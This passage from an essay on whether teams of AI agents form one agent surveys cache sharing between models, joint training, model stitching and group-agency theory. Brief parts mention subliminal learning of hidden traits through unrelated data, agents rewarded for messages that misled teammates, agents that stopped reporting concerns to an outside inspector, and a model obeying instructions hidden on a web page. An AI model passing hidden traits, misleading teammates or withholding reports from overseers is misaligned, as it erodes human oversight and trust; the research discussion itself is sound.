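as small as possible, where y is the sender's vector and z is the receiver's for the same sentence. This needs no examples of the task. Between Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, the matrix improved four of the seven test scores, including law from 30% to 45%, and lowered three, including psychology from 85% to 70%. The two models come from the same developer, so even closely related models may not match well enough for one simple matrix to work everywhere.

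### Do models come to share a code on their own?

Agents would have less need for a converter if separately trained models came to share the same internal representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of different models, even image models and text models, become more alike as the models get larger and better. They suggest this happens because all the models learn about the same world.

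"Alike" here means that the models represent the same things as similar to each other. Two maps of a city can show the same distances even if one has north at the top and the other has east, but coordinates read off one map will point to the wrong place on the other. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a simple conversion, such as a rotation, could connect two models, but it doesn't imply that their vectors are interchangeable without one.

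Ramesh and Li mention the hypothesis as one possible explanation for a surprising result. They inserted vectors from one family of models into another without conversion, and the receiving models still worked. On grade-school math, a Llama model scored 58% alone and 75% with a vector from a Qwen model. A Gemma model scored 45% alone, 55% with a vector from Qwen and 60% with one from Llama. Text debates between the same pairs reached 75%, 50% and 55%, respectively.

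This is weak evidence for a common code. In biography writing, the vectors raised the score by a point or less in two of the three pairs and lowered it by ten points in the third. The receiver also read every question itself and lost only one of its own vectors, which Ramesh and Li offer as their other explanation. Inserting a vector from an unrelated question would show how much of the gain depends on what the vector means.

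In 2025, researchers described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A second model trained on this data tended to acquire the trait, but generally only if both models had started from the same weights.

Some simple mathematics makes this less mysterious. Let w be the common starting weights and w + δ the weights of the first model after it has acquired the trait. If δ is small, the outputs of the two models differ by about J · δ, where J is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each weight. Training the second model to imitate the first moves its weights by

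step = η · Jᵀ · J · δ

where η is the size of the training step. The product of this step with δ is η · ‖J · δ‖², which is never negative. So imitation moves the second model in the direction of the first one's change, or at worst not at all, whatever the data are about. A model with other starting weights has a different J, and nothing guarantees the same result.

Subliminal learning shows that the information a receiver gets from text depends on the receiver. Training on the same list of numbers can give one model a preference and have no comparable effect on another, and counting the bits in the list would miss this difference. Because the effect works through training, it doesn't show that copies pass hidden messages to each other in conversation.

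### If two agents switch from text to caches

Suppose a planner and a solver run on copies of one model. The planner writes out all of its reasoning, and the solver reads it and answers the question. Now suppose the solver receives the planner's cache instead of the text, while the instructions, task and order of turns stay the same. Does this change make the two agents one?

There is a reasonable case that agents that exchange caches form a single agent. Another model could replace a solver that reads text, but only a copy of the same model can replace one that reads caches. By Clark's test of whether a part is easy to replace, the two agents are therefore more like parts of one thing. The traffic between them is also intense and has no simple structure, which Haugeland takes as a sign that two components have merged. A chain like LatentMAS has a single cache that keeps growing while the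 software inserts one role prompt after another. This is hard to distinguish from one agent whose user asks it to plan, then criticize, then revise, then answer. Jin and colleagues package groups of cache-sharing agents so that the rest of a system can treat each group as a single ordinary agent.

The argument against counting two copies as one agent when they pass a cache instead of text is that this mainly changes which run does the computing. A copy that reads the complete text can already work out nearly everything the cache contains, and it would be strange if moving that computation changed the number of agents. Software that serves a single agent may also delete its cache between turns to save memory and rebuild it from the transcript when the user returns. If passing a cache merged two agents into one, rebuilding a cache from text should split one agent into two, but nobody counts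 agents that way.

The switch also leaves the agents' goals the same. If the copy that prosecutes and the copy that defends exchanged caches, each would have more detail about the other's case, but they would still aim for opposite verdicts. There is also no natural point at which the change would happen. The software can send one layer of the cache, two, or all 36, and the agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests worked together best when it sent one.

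The stronger case seems to be that exchanging internal states didn't make the planner and solver one agent. They look like one agent because they share a task, weights and a single line of reasoning, and they already shared all of these when they exchanged text. The solver did become harder to replace, but this is a matter of compatibility, and a phone that works only with its maker's charger is still a separate device from the charger.

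A defender of the line could answer that the experiment changes only one of the three properties in the integration argument. It gives the planner and solver a wide channel. They already shared a code, but they have not been trained to work together. The layers of a transformer learned to use one another's vectors over trillions of tokens. The solver has had no such training with the planner's cache, which may be why it often does worse with the whole cache than with a small part of it.

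## Training together and training apart

A defender of the integration argument can say that a planner and a solver that exchange caches are still two agents because nobody trained them to work together. On this view, joint training is the decisive property. Developers can train the parts of a system in at least five ways, only some of which adjust the parts to one another.

| Arrangement | Example | Does training register one part's effect on another? |
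| :- | :- | :- |
| **Gradients pass through the channel between the parts** | The layers of a transformer | Yes, for every number that one part sends |
| **The parts share weights but run separately** | Copies of one model on a team | Only if copies meet one another during training |
| **The parts exchange text and train on a common reward** | A team of language models that gets one score for its work | Yes, but only through the final result |
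| **Developers train the parts separately and combine them later** | Expert modules that end up in one network | No, apart from any fitting afterwards |
| **Developers train the parts separately and prompt them to cooperate** | Models from two companies on one team | No |

The arrangements can overlap. A team can consist of copies of one model and also train on a common reward.

### What the sender learns from a gradient and from a reward

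Many teams learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the ones that earned a high reward more likely. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) uses a small example with a sender and a receiver to show what this leaves out. The version below adapts that example with illustrative numbers.

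The sender and the receiver each see one random bit. The sender passes a number m to the receiver, which then chooses 0 or 1. The right choice is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. Both parts get a reward of +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. The receiver needs to know the sender's bit to do better than chance, but at the start m has no meaning.

Suppose the sender's bit is 0 and the receiver still chooses at random. Whatever number m the sender passes, the reward is +1 half the time and −1 half the time. Every message earns zero on average, so the sender has no reason to prefer one over another. The reward becomes informative only once the receiver's choices depend on m, and the receiver has no reason to use m while it is meaningless.

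Now suppose that the receiver predicts the reward for each choice, and that its prediction happens to depend slightly on m. It predicts 0.1 · m for the choice that equals its own bit and −0.1 · m for the other. Training reduces the squared error of the prediction, and the gradient passes back through m to the sender:

gradient for m = 2 · (prediction − reward) · (change in the prediction per unit of m)

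With m at 0, the prediction is also 0. If the sender's bit is 0, there are four equally likely cases.

| Receiver's bit | Choice | Reward | Change in prediction per unit of m | Gradient for m |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

The rewards cancel but the gradients don't, so gradient descent raises m. If the sender's bit is 1, every reward changes sign, the gradient is +0.2 and m falls. After some steps the sign of m reveals the sender's bit, and the receiver's weights change so that it relies more on m.

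The gradient works because it depends on what the receiver saw, what it chose, and how its prediction would have changed if the message had been slightly different. The reward depends only on the outcome and is a single number for the whole attempt, while the gradient has one entry for each number the sender passed, such as 4,096 entries for a vector of that width.

### Networks that their designers called teams

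In 2016, two groups of researchers built systems that they described as several agents but trained through the channel between them.

Foerster and colleagues called their method differentiable inter-agent learning, or DIAL. During training, one agent's output goes straight into the other's network as a real number with random noise added, and gradients flow back along the same path. The noise pushes the sender toward two well-separated values. After training, the software rounds each message to a single bit and the agents run separately.

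"Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" compares DIAL with agents that had the same one-bit channel but learned what to send by trial and error. In one task, each of two agents saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's digit after exchanging four usable bits, slightly more than the 3.3 needed. The trial-and-error agents failed to learn the task, while the DIAL agents worked out a binary code for the digits. Another task was based on a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time, can leave a light on or off, and must announce when all of them have been there. With three prisoners, every method found the best strategy. With four, DIAL agents that shared weights did best, and trial-and-error agents with separate weights did no better than agents that couldn't communicate.

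The comparison changes only the training and keeps the channel the same. It also shows that agents can be trained together and still have very little bandwidth between them when they run, since the DIAL agents learn as one network and then run as separate networks connected by a one-bit channel.

CommNet, the system in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* by Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), keeps a wide channel after training. Each agent has a vector for its current state, and at every communication step it receives the average of the others' vectors:

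next state of agent j = f(state of j, average of the other agents' states)

A transformer whose heads attended equally to every other position would work much like CommNet. In one test, five agents were drawn at random from a pool of 500, and each had to pull a different one of five levers while knowing only its own identity. Agents that couldn't communicate covered 59% of the levers, less than the 67% that random pulls would cover. CommNet agents covered 94% after reinforcement learning and 99% when trained on the right answers.

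In a second test, cars had to cross a junction without colliding, and each could see only the squares next to it. Collisions occurred in 20.6% of runs without communication, 15.8% when the cars exchanged discrete symbols and 2.2% with CommNet. The symbols differed from CommNet's vectors both in width and in how the cars learned to use them, so we can't tell from this result how much of the difference came from the training and how much from the channel. On a harder map with four junctions, the three rates were 26.9%, 28.2% and 22.5%, and they varied by about six points between runs.

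Sukhbaatar and colleagues assume that every agent receives the full reward regardless of its contribution. They write that it then makes no difference whether each agent has its own controller or all are "pieces of a larger model controlling all agents". This is mathematically correct, because one function can always represent several. But it is equally true of the agents that couldn't communicate, whose separate controllers also form one large function with no connections between its parts. Two strangers who happened to want the same thing would count as one agent by this standard, so the equivalence doesn't determine how many agents there are.

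### Training teams of language models

Gradients can't pass through ordinary text because the sender chooses discrete tokens. A tiny change in its weights either leaves a token unchanged or replaces it with another. Developers therefore mostly use reinforcement learning to train teams that write messages, and their methods differ in how precisely they assign credit.

In MAPoRL, a method from Park, Han and Guo (2025), several language models answer a question independently and then discuss it. A scoring model rates the answer and adds incentives for corrective and persuasive contributions. Park, Han and Guo found that training the models individually was not enough for effective collaboration, but training them together improved it, including on kinds of task the training hadn't covered.

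*Stronger-MAS* (2025) gives each agent a mixture of a team reward and a reward for its own role:

reward of agent i = α · (team reward) + (role reward of agent i)

When one agent writes a program and another writes tests for it, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. Role rewards give each agent clearer feedback, but badly chosen ones can bring back conflict. If sharing a discovery raised the team reward by 0.2 but lowered the agent's role reward by 0.3, then with α = 1 the agent would do better by not sharing it.

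*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a more precise method. One model plays every member of a team, and the software samples several replies at each turn so that training can compare them in the same conversation. It then rewards the parts of a message that share information separately from the parts that request it. This identifies which of the sender's sentences was useful, but not how a slightly different sentence would have changed the receiver.

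At the other extreme, every token in an attempt gets the same credit. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained an agent team organized like a company. A "CEO" agent can hire up to eight specialists, and they all share files and a message board. All the agents run on the same weights, and the developers did not try to estimate what each one contributed. The team attempts each task 16 times. If an attempt scores above the average of the 16, training makes every token the agents wrote in it more likely, including any message that misled a teammate. This can still work, because over many attempts misleading messages should turn up more often in the bad ones. Kimi K2.5's developers instead froze the subagents and trained only the agent that directs them, partly because it was unclear which agent deserved the credit.

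Avalon-M1-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. After training, a team with eight specialists beat a single agent running the same model on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average lead across all 16 was 3.6 points. Zarov and colleagues report that the gains were largest on knowledge work that agents can divide among themselves. On a benchmark of difficult mathematical proofs, the score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. The team did worse than the single agent on two of the three programming benchmarks.

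A comparison with Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA built from the same base model, suggests that training for teamwork mattered. Putting Nemotron into the same company structure lowered its scores on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. The two models also differed in the rest of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork training. Much of the team's lead came from extra computation. A single agent with the same number of output tokens recovered about four fifths of that lead, and eight independent agents, with a final choice among their results, scored about as well as the team. By the developers' estimate, the team needed about a third of the single agent's time and just over half the independent agents' time.

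The agents also changed how they worked together. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from about 10% to nearly 60%. On software projects, the teams at first usually gave each specialist a component to build. Later they more often made one agent responsible for the code and had others test and review it.

### Parts trained apart and then joined

FlexOlmo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2025, shows that parts of one network can be trained separately. Like gpt-oss, it is a mixture of experts, in which a router picks experts for each token. Each owner of a private dataset starts from the same public model, keeps it frozen and trains a new expert next to it without sharing the data. The developers then combine all the experts into one network without any further joint training. Users can also leave an expert out.

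The finished network has one residual stream and produces one set of probabilities for the next token. It would be strange to call it several agents but call an ordinary mixture of experts with the same structure one agent. However, the experts are not wholly unrelated, because every owner fitted an expert to the same public model. The experts therefore write to the stream in ways that are compatible with that model.

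Researchers have also joined parts of separately trained networks, a technique called model stitching. In 2021, Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak reported connecting the lower layers of one image network to the upper layers of another with the same design but different starting weights. They trained only a simple connecting layer, and accuracy dropped very little. Here too, some part of the system has to learn how the others work, because the connecting layer converts one network's internal representations into a form the other can use. Both cases suggest that the parts need to fit together, but that they can do so without being trained all at once.

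### What joint training might contribute to agency

Joint training could matter to agency for two reasons. It fits the parts to a common end, so we can explain what each part does by how it contributes to that end. It also tends to remove conflict between them. If a component did something that raised the loss, gradient descent would weaken it, whatever else the component achieved.

Both require a common objective. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The gradient passes from the second network back through the image to the first, as in DIAL, but the first is trained to fool the second. The two networks become finely adapted to each other although their objectives are opposed. A gradient through the channel fits parts to one another, but makes them work together only if they have the same objective.

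Biologists have a similar problem deciding what counts as one organism. In *Beyond society* (2009), David Queller and Joan Strassmann propose that an organism is a group of simpler units with near-unanimous cooperation and almost no conflict. By this standard, some insect colonies and some partnerships between species are organisms. In their view, several familiar features of organisms aren't essential, including physical contact between the parts, close genetic relatedness, genes that pass to the next generation together, and membership in the same species.

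The features that the integration argument relies on have fairly close counterparts in biology. A wide channel resembles physical contact, shared weights resemble relatedness, and joint training resembles passing on genes together, since both make each part's success depend on the others. Queller and Strassmann treat the biological features as things that help produce cooperation or often accompany it, not as what makes something an organism. If the same is true of agents, joint training is a typical cause of unity, but a group could become unified in other ways.

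Their account also addresses a problem with Simon's, under which cubicles, rooms and buildings all have boundaries. *The social organism* adds the condition that nothing above the level of the organism is as unified as the organism. A person cooperates with colleagues, but a firm is much less unified than a body. For an agent team, this condition would mean looking for the highest level at which conflict almost disappears.

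The comparison has limits. An organism need not be an agent in the philosophical sense, since a plant is an organism and may have no goals. Cells also have interests, at least in the sense that natural selection can favor a cell that copies itself at the body's expense, so their cooperation can't be taken for granted. An attention head has nothing comparable to gain. The heads that stop GPT-2 from repeating "John" counteract what another head would otherwise do, but this is no more a conflict of interest than a car's brakes working against its engine. A transformer therefore passes the test fairly easily, and the test is more informative about teams, whose members might want different things.

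Shared weights are a weaker guarantee against conflict than shared genes. According to *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, there was no conflict when many-celled life began, because the cells were clones and their evolutionary interests coincided completely. A clone's evolutionary interest is the survival of its genes, which every other clone shares. But the aims of a copy of a language model also depend on its instructions, as with the two copies that prosecute and defend the same person.

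### Is joint training necessary or sufficient?

FlexOlmo is evidence that joint training isn't necessary, and biology offers more dramatic examples. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Aphids depend on *Buchnera* bacteria, which live in special cells inside the aphid, supply it with nutrients and pass from mother to offspring. Aphids and *Buchnera* can't survive without each other, and biologists know of little or no conflict between them. Their ancestors evolved separately for a very long time before they joined.

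A defender could reply that the partners have evolved together ever since, and that stitched networks likewise need a trained connecting layer. That seems right, and it suggests the weaker claim that one agent's parts must be fitted to one another somehow. But that claim doesn't separate a model from a team, because instructions, shared procedures and practice also fit a team's members to one another, though perhaps less thoroughly.

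Tests by Zarov and colleagues suggest that joint training isn't sufficient to make copies of a model act as one agent. Training rewarded the copies only as a group, and the tests used tasks outside that training. In a stag hunt, each of eight copies chooses between a hare, which pays four tokens for certain, and a stag, which pays more but only if at least six copies choose it. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end. The copies' written reasoning didn't become more selfish, but it focused more on the risk that others wouldn't join in.

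The pattern was more complicated in a game where each copy could contribute to a common pool. Contributions peaked at 81% of what the copies had, fell to 31% and ended at about half. When the copies could punish those who gave too little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. Similarly, the biology paper *Contextual organismality* argues that the same group may behave as an organism in some conditions and not in others.

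These games gave each copy its own payoff, which the training tasks never did, so they aren't evidence that the team had internal conflicts while building software. But they show that agents trained on a common reward can still pursue separate ends as soon as a situation gives them some. This is a problem for the claim that joint training makes one agent, because it's hard to see how one agent's parts could fail to trust one another when they need to act together.

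Another test points the other way. Agents in a simulated company could report a concern about their organization to an independent inspector. Early in training, at least one agent did so in every run, but from the halfway point onward this happened in at most 7% of runs. The agents still never took control from the humans. The team might have become more of a closed unit, like an organism. Zarov and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that nothing in training rewarded reports to outsiders, but their experiments don't show which is right.

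### History or present organization

Joint training is a fact about the past, and this makes it an odd basis for counting agents now. Suppose a random number generator produced, by an incredible coincidence, exactly the same weights as those of a trained transformer. The two networks would give the same answers to every question and respond in the same way to any damage. It would be very strange if the trained one were a single agent and the other were a collection of parts. (Philosophers know a similar case from Donald Davidson, who imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating his exact double.)

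Some philosophers think history does matter in such cases. On their view, a heart is *for* pumping blood because pumping is why hearts survived natural selection, so an accidental copy of a heart wouldn't be for anything. Likewise, a head in the accidental network would have no function, and the network might have no goals. But this is a reason to doubt that the network is an agent at all, not to count it as several agents.

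There seems to be another reason why biologists need history to decide what counts as one organism. A warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick cooperates with it perfectly, yet nobody thinks the two birds form one organism, presumably because the warbler's behavior evolved to feed its own young. Similarly, a language model that follows instructions an attacker has hidden on a web page may work very smoothly with the attacker's own agent without the two forming one agent.

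However, present facts can probably explain both cases. The warbler feeds the chick by mistake, and would have no reason to if it could recognize the chick. The model might stop if it could tell where the instructions came from. How the parts would behave in other circumstances is part of their present organization, and we can test it without knowing how they came to be that way. In slides for a conference talk, Queller likewise defines the organism by the *actual* cooperation and conflict among its parts.

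Training history is still useful as evidence. If we know that two layers trained together for trillions of tokens, we can expect, before running any tests, that they will fit each other. But parts that trained together can later work against each other. Two rival companies could each deploy a copy of Avalon-M1-Mini and instruct it to win the same contract. The copies' record of joint training would be unchanged, but they would be competing with each other.

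## Groups that act as one agent over narrow channels

If what counts is how a system's parts work together now, we need to know what kind of organization makes them one agent. Several philosophers and computer scientists have answered this question for groups without appealing to bandwidth. They ask whether a group's judgments fit together, or whether a model with only one agent predicts what the group does. By these standards, some groups whose members exchange only a few bits are agents. This is the main challenge to premise 3 of the integration argument, which holds that nothing is one agent without a wide channel, a shared code and joint training.

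### Three judges and six votes

The best-known account comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit in *Group Agency* (2011). In their view, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it to change them, and a capacity to process these states and act on them. Their simplest example is a small robot that looks for fallen cylinders on a table and stands them up. A group can also meet these conditions, even if its members don't have the same beliefs or desires. The conditions don't require any particular amount of communication between the parts.

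A group can fail to act as one agent by contradicting itself. Pettit's essay *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) includes an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant should get a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or the defendant was forced to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
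| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| **Majority** | No | No | Yes |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but if the court decides every question by majority, it grants a retrial while rejecting both possible grounds for it. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma.

The judges can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two grounds and applying the law to the results, which leads the court to refuse the retrial. Each judge casts two yes-or-no votes, so the exchange takes six bits. Voting only on the retrial would take three bits and would also avoid a contradiction, but the court would have no reasons for its decision that a majority accepts.

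When the court votes on the grounds, it reaches a conclusion that two of its three members reject. List and Pettit take results like this as evidence that a group's view isn't just a summary of its members' views, and that the group can be an agent in its own right.

The dilemma can also arise over time, when nobody has decided which questions are the premises. Suppose three AI agents share a research budget and vote on three proposals during the day.

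| | Spend at most $100? | Buy the first dataset for $60? | Buy the second dataset for $60? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent C | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each agent's plan is coherent, but the team's plan is to spend $120 under a $100 limit. A shared list of past decisions would prevent this by ruling out the second dataset without a vote, since the team would already have agreed to the limit and the first dataset. The outcome would then depend on the order of the votes, because a team that voted on the datasets first would have dropped the limit instead.

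List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are linked in this way, no rule can accept every combination of coherent individual views, give every member the same weight, treat every question alike, and always produce a complete and coherent set of group judgments. This holds even when the rule can use all of each member's views on the questions, so a wider channel would not remove the dilemma by itself. It might still help members persuade one another until their views no longer conflict.

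Critics of group agency point out that members can vote strategically. Suppose judge A wants the retrial badly enough to vote yes on both grounds. A and B then both vote yes on the confession question, and the court orders a retrial because the confession was forced, which only B believes. The critics think we would understand this court better as three people trying to get their way than as one agent with beliefs.

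The objection works against groups whose members care more about particular outcomes than about the procedure. It is weaker against groups whose members mostly vote honestly, as judges may well do. Bandwidth can also matter here, because A's false vote would be harder to hide if the judges could inspect each other's full assessments of the evidence.

### Rational unity

Carol Rovane, a philosopher at Columbia University, thinks List and Pettit should go further. They accept that groups can be real agents but still treat each human being as a natural person, and Rovane (2014) considers this combination unstable. In her view, rational unity makes something an agent. This roughly means reaching judgments that take all the relevant considerations into account and then acting on them. She holds that rational unity is "always a product of effort and will", so nobody has it simply by being born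 with one body.

John Locke held that a person extends as far as a single consciousness does. According to Metapsychology's review of Rovane's earlier book, *The Bounds of Agency*, she replaces consciousness with a rational point of view, so a group wouldn't have to be conscious to be a person. One consequence the review describes is that several human beings can make up one group person. Another is that one human being can contain several persons, if parts of that human being pursue their own unifying projects and each part is committed to being rational.

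Suppose two people run a bakery, and one wants to open on Sundays for the money while the other wants a day off. If each does what seems best from their own point of view, one may turn up on Sunday to a shop that the other has locked. If they weigh the money against the day off together, reach one decision and both act on it, they are deciding as one, at least about the bakery. A short conversation can be enough for this. But someone who keeps work and family so separate that reasons from one never count in the other may have two points of view, despite the rich connections inside their brain.

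Rovane thinks that group agency usually weakens the members' own agency. The more the bakers act on their joint judgment, the less each acts on their own judgment about their whole life. Other philosophers argue that the members of even a perfectly unified group could remain rational agents. This problem rarely arises for a subagent in an AI team, because it normally has no life outside the task for the team to take over.

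By this standard, a transformer isn't one agent just because its layers are well connected. If a model recommends opposite courses of action in two conversations and nothing ever brings the two recommendations together, it lacks the unity Rovane has in mind, despite its wide residual stream. Her account is harder to apply to an AI team, because it isn't clear what would count as a commitment by the team. A language model will readily write that it is committed to the team's goal, so that statement alone is weak evidence.

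### Predicting a group with a single agent

Behavior is easier to check than commitment. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes calling a group a collective agent when its behavior can be predicted by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. The predictions have to hold when circumstances change, because almost any single action fits some goal.

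They make this precise with causal abstraction, a method for checking whether a simple model of a system is faithful to a detailed one. Simon's building, with its two rooms of two cubicles each, is a good example. A detailed model has four temperatures, and a simple one has only the average for each room. Suppose a heater warms one cubicle by ten degrees, or both cubicles in the room by five. Either way, the room's average goes up by five degrees, and the two averages then change in exactly the same way. We can work out what happens in the detailed model and take averages at the end, or take averages at the start and use the simple model, and get the same answer:

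translation of (detailed model after change y) = simple model after (translation of y)

If this holds for every change that has a translation, the simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. Jørgensen and colleagues extend the method to systems that contain agents. Their detailed model has one decision-maker for each group member, and their simple model may have one for the whole group. The changes include new payoffs and new policies, so the simple model has to predict how the group would adapt.

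Anything, even a stone, can be called an agent if its supposed goal is one that every outcome satisfies equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent nontrivial only if its policy differs between at least two situations. They also prove that a group whose members never adapt their policies to anything can't be a nontrivial agent, provided that the simple model doesn't merge different situations that the group could respond to.

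Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic aims only to predict accurately, and the actor aims only to get a high prediction from the critic, so neither aims for the reward itself.

With illustrative numbers, suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 does so with probability 0.9. Otherwise the system ends up in state 0. The chance of a reward is 0.8 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 0. An accurate critic predicts

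action 0: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

action 1: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

and the actor chooses action 1. If somebody swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.66 and 0.17, and the actor switches to action 0. Someone who ignored the critic and simply assumed one agent that wants the reward would have predicted both choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this works for any probabilities. Other researchers had suggested in 2023 that one could view the system this way, but without giving an argument for it.

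According to a standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram, neither the actor nor the critic has any reason to influence the state. Viewed as a single agent, the pair does have a reason, because state 1 gives a higher reward. The critic sends the actor only two numbers, and the actor's choice depends only on which is larger, so one bit is enough to make the pair act as one agent.

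The proof covers only a single decision and a critic that predicts perfectly, while a real critic is often wrong, especially early in training. The simple model also leaves out the critic's predictions, so it can't show what happens when they change. If an engineer tampered with the critic so that it always overrated action 0, the system would pursue the wrong score, and the assumption that it wants the reward would fail. Whether a system counts as one agent therefore depends partly on which changes we test.

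### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely several groups come to being one agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its own pollution level, q, and each citizen has a utility of the form

utility = a · q − b · q² − d · Q²

where Q is the pollution of all five countries together, and a, b and d differ between citizens. The first two terms could stand for the benefits of industry, which shrink as industry grows, and the last for the harm from worldwide pollution. The researchers then lowered a for various citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the pollution levels at which no citizen would gain by voting differently.

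The simple model has five agents, one per country, with utilities of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' preferences, and the researchers tested its predictions on 500 new cases. The baseline always predicts that pollution levels stay the same. The table gives the average error, summed over the five countries.

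| Voting rule | How the country decides | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens report their utilities, payments make honesty pay, and the country maximizes the total | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | The country adopts the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, the country is exactly one agent, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a utility of the same form, with a, b and d each summed over the citizens. The small remaining error comes from the neural network's estimates. Median voting has no such guarantee, but the single-agent view still cut the error by 88.6%. For the random dictator, the single-agent view did worse than the baseline.

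These results don't track bandwidth well. Under median voting, a citizen contributes one number and never talks to anyone. Under the random dictator, the country follows one citizen's perfectly coherent preferences at every moment, but the citizen keeps changing, so the country has no stable goal. Some of the error comes from the random draw, which no deterministic model could predict. If the dictator were always the same citizen, the country would pass the test perfectly with no information from anyone else. That suggests a weakness in the test, because the country would count as one agent when the agency belongs to one person.

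The test also finds agents at more than one level. A country that passes still has citizens with their own utilities, and the detailed model remains correct. Sharing a goal isn't enough to pass, since two agents with the same payoff can settle on an outcome that a single agent would reject. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept with unrealistic assumptions. They suggest language-model teams as an application but didn't test any.

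### Ten agents and one bit per round

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested groups of language models that had a very narrow channel. In each round, ten GPT-4.1 agents each propose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They all then get the same feedback, "too high" or "too low". They can't send messages, see each other's guesses or find out the group's size, so each gets about one bit of information per round.

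The task is hard because sensible agents tend to do the same thing. Suppose the target is 125 and all ten agents keep guessing the middle of the remaining range. They guess 25, 12, 18, 15 and 13, for sums of 250, 120, 180, 150 and 130. The target lies between ten guesses of 12 and ten of 13, so the group can't hit it unless some members guess different numbers, such as five guessing 12 and five guessing 13.

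To detect coordination, Riedl looked for synergy, the information that several parts give together but not separately. The three coin tosses that reveal only together whether the number of heads is odd are an example. One of Riedl's measures applies this idea to the whole group:

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X_1 now; V next) + … + I(X_10 now; V next)]

Here V is the group's error, X_k is agent k's deviation from an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information. A positive S means that the group's present error gives more information about its next error than the members' guesses do when the information from each guess is measured separately and added up. S falls when agents duplicate each other, because the formula then subtracts the same information several times. A second measure captures synergy between pairs of agents. Riedl compared the scores with those for shuffled data, in which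 any real coordination would disappear.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint. The second also gave each agent a personality, such as a quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to consider what the other agents might do.

All three prompts produced synergy above chance on the whole-group measure when Riedl combined the evidence from all groups. Taken singly, only about 3.5% of groups were significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. The pair measure gave 37% for the plain prompt, 44% with personalities and only 18% with the instruction to consider others. But groups with that instruction were the only ones that still showed synergy against a stricter baseline, which removes the effects of agents that follow the feedback without coordinating.

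Other results are clearer. Agents with personalities settled into more stable roles, such as regularly guessing higher than the rest, and the roles were even more stable when the agents were also told to consider the others. The guesses of three members helped to predict the group's next error only in groups with this extra instruction. These guesses predicted it no better than those of the best pair among the three, which suggests that the members adjusted to the shared feedback and didn't form more intricate arrangements.

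All three conditions used the same channel of one bit per round, so its width can't explain why the groups coordinated differently. The prompts changed how the agents used that bit. Coordination differed between prompts, but the success rates of GPT-4.1 groups didn't differ significantly. Riedl found that neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents duplicate) predicted success on its own, and that groups did better when they had both. Successful groups seem to need members who differ but work toward the same target.

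Riedl describes the groups with the extra instruction as integrated, goal-directed units, which may be too generous if it means that each group is an agent. Synergy measures how the parts of a system depend on one another, and Riedl notes that it also appears in very simple systems and doesn't imply sophisticated thought. The agents also received their common goal in the prompt, so the experiment can't show that the group formed a goal of its own. Text allows much more coordination than this game does, and METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported in August 2026 on a large group of AI agents that coordinated by text.

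### What a narrow channel costs

A defender of the bandwidth view can accept all these cases and reply that the unity in them is fragile, expensive or slow.

The guessing game supports the claim that coordinating over a narrow channel hurts performance. A single agent that chose the sum itself could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen3 agents failed in 25% to 49% of their attempts, depending on the model and the prompt, and groups of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B failed in at least 86%.

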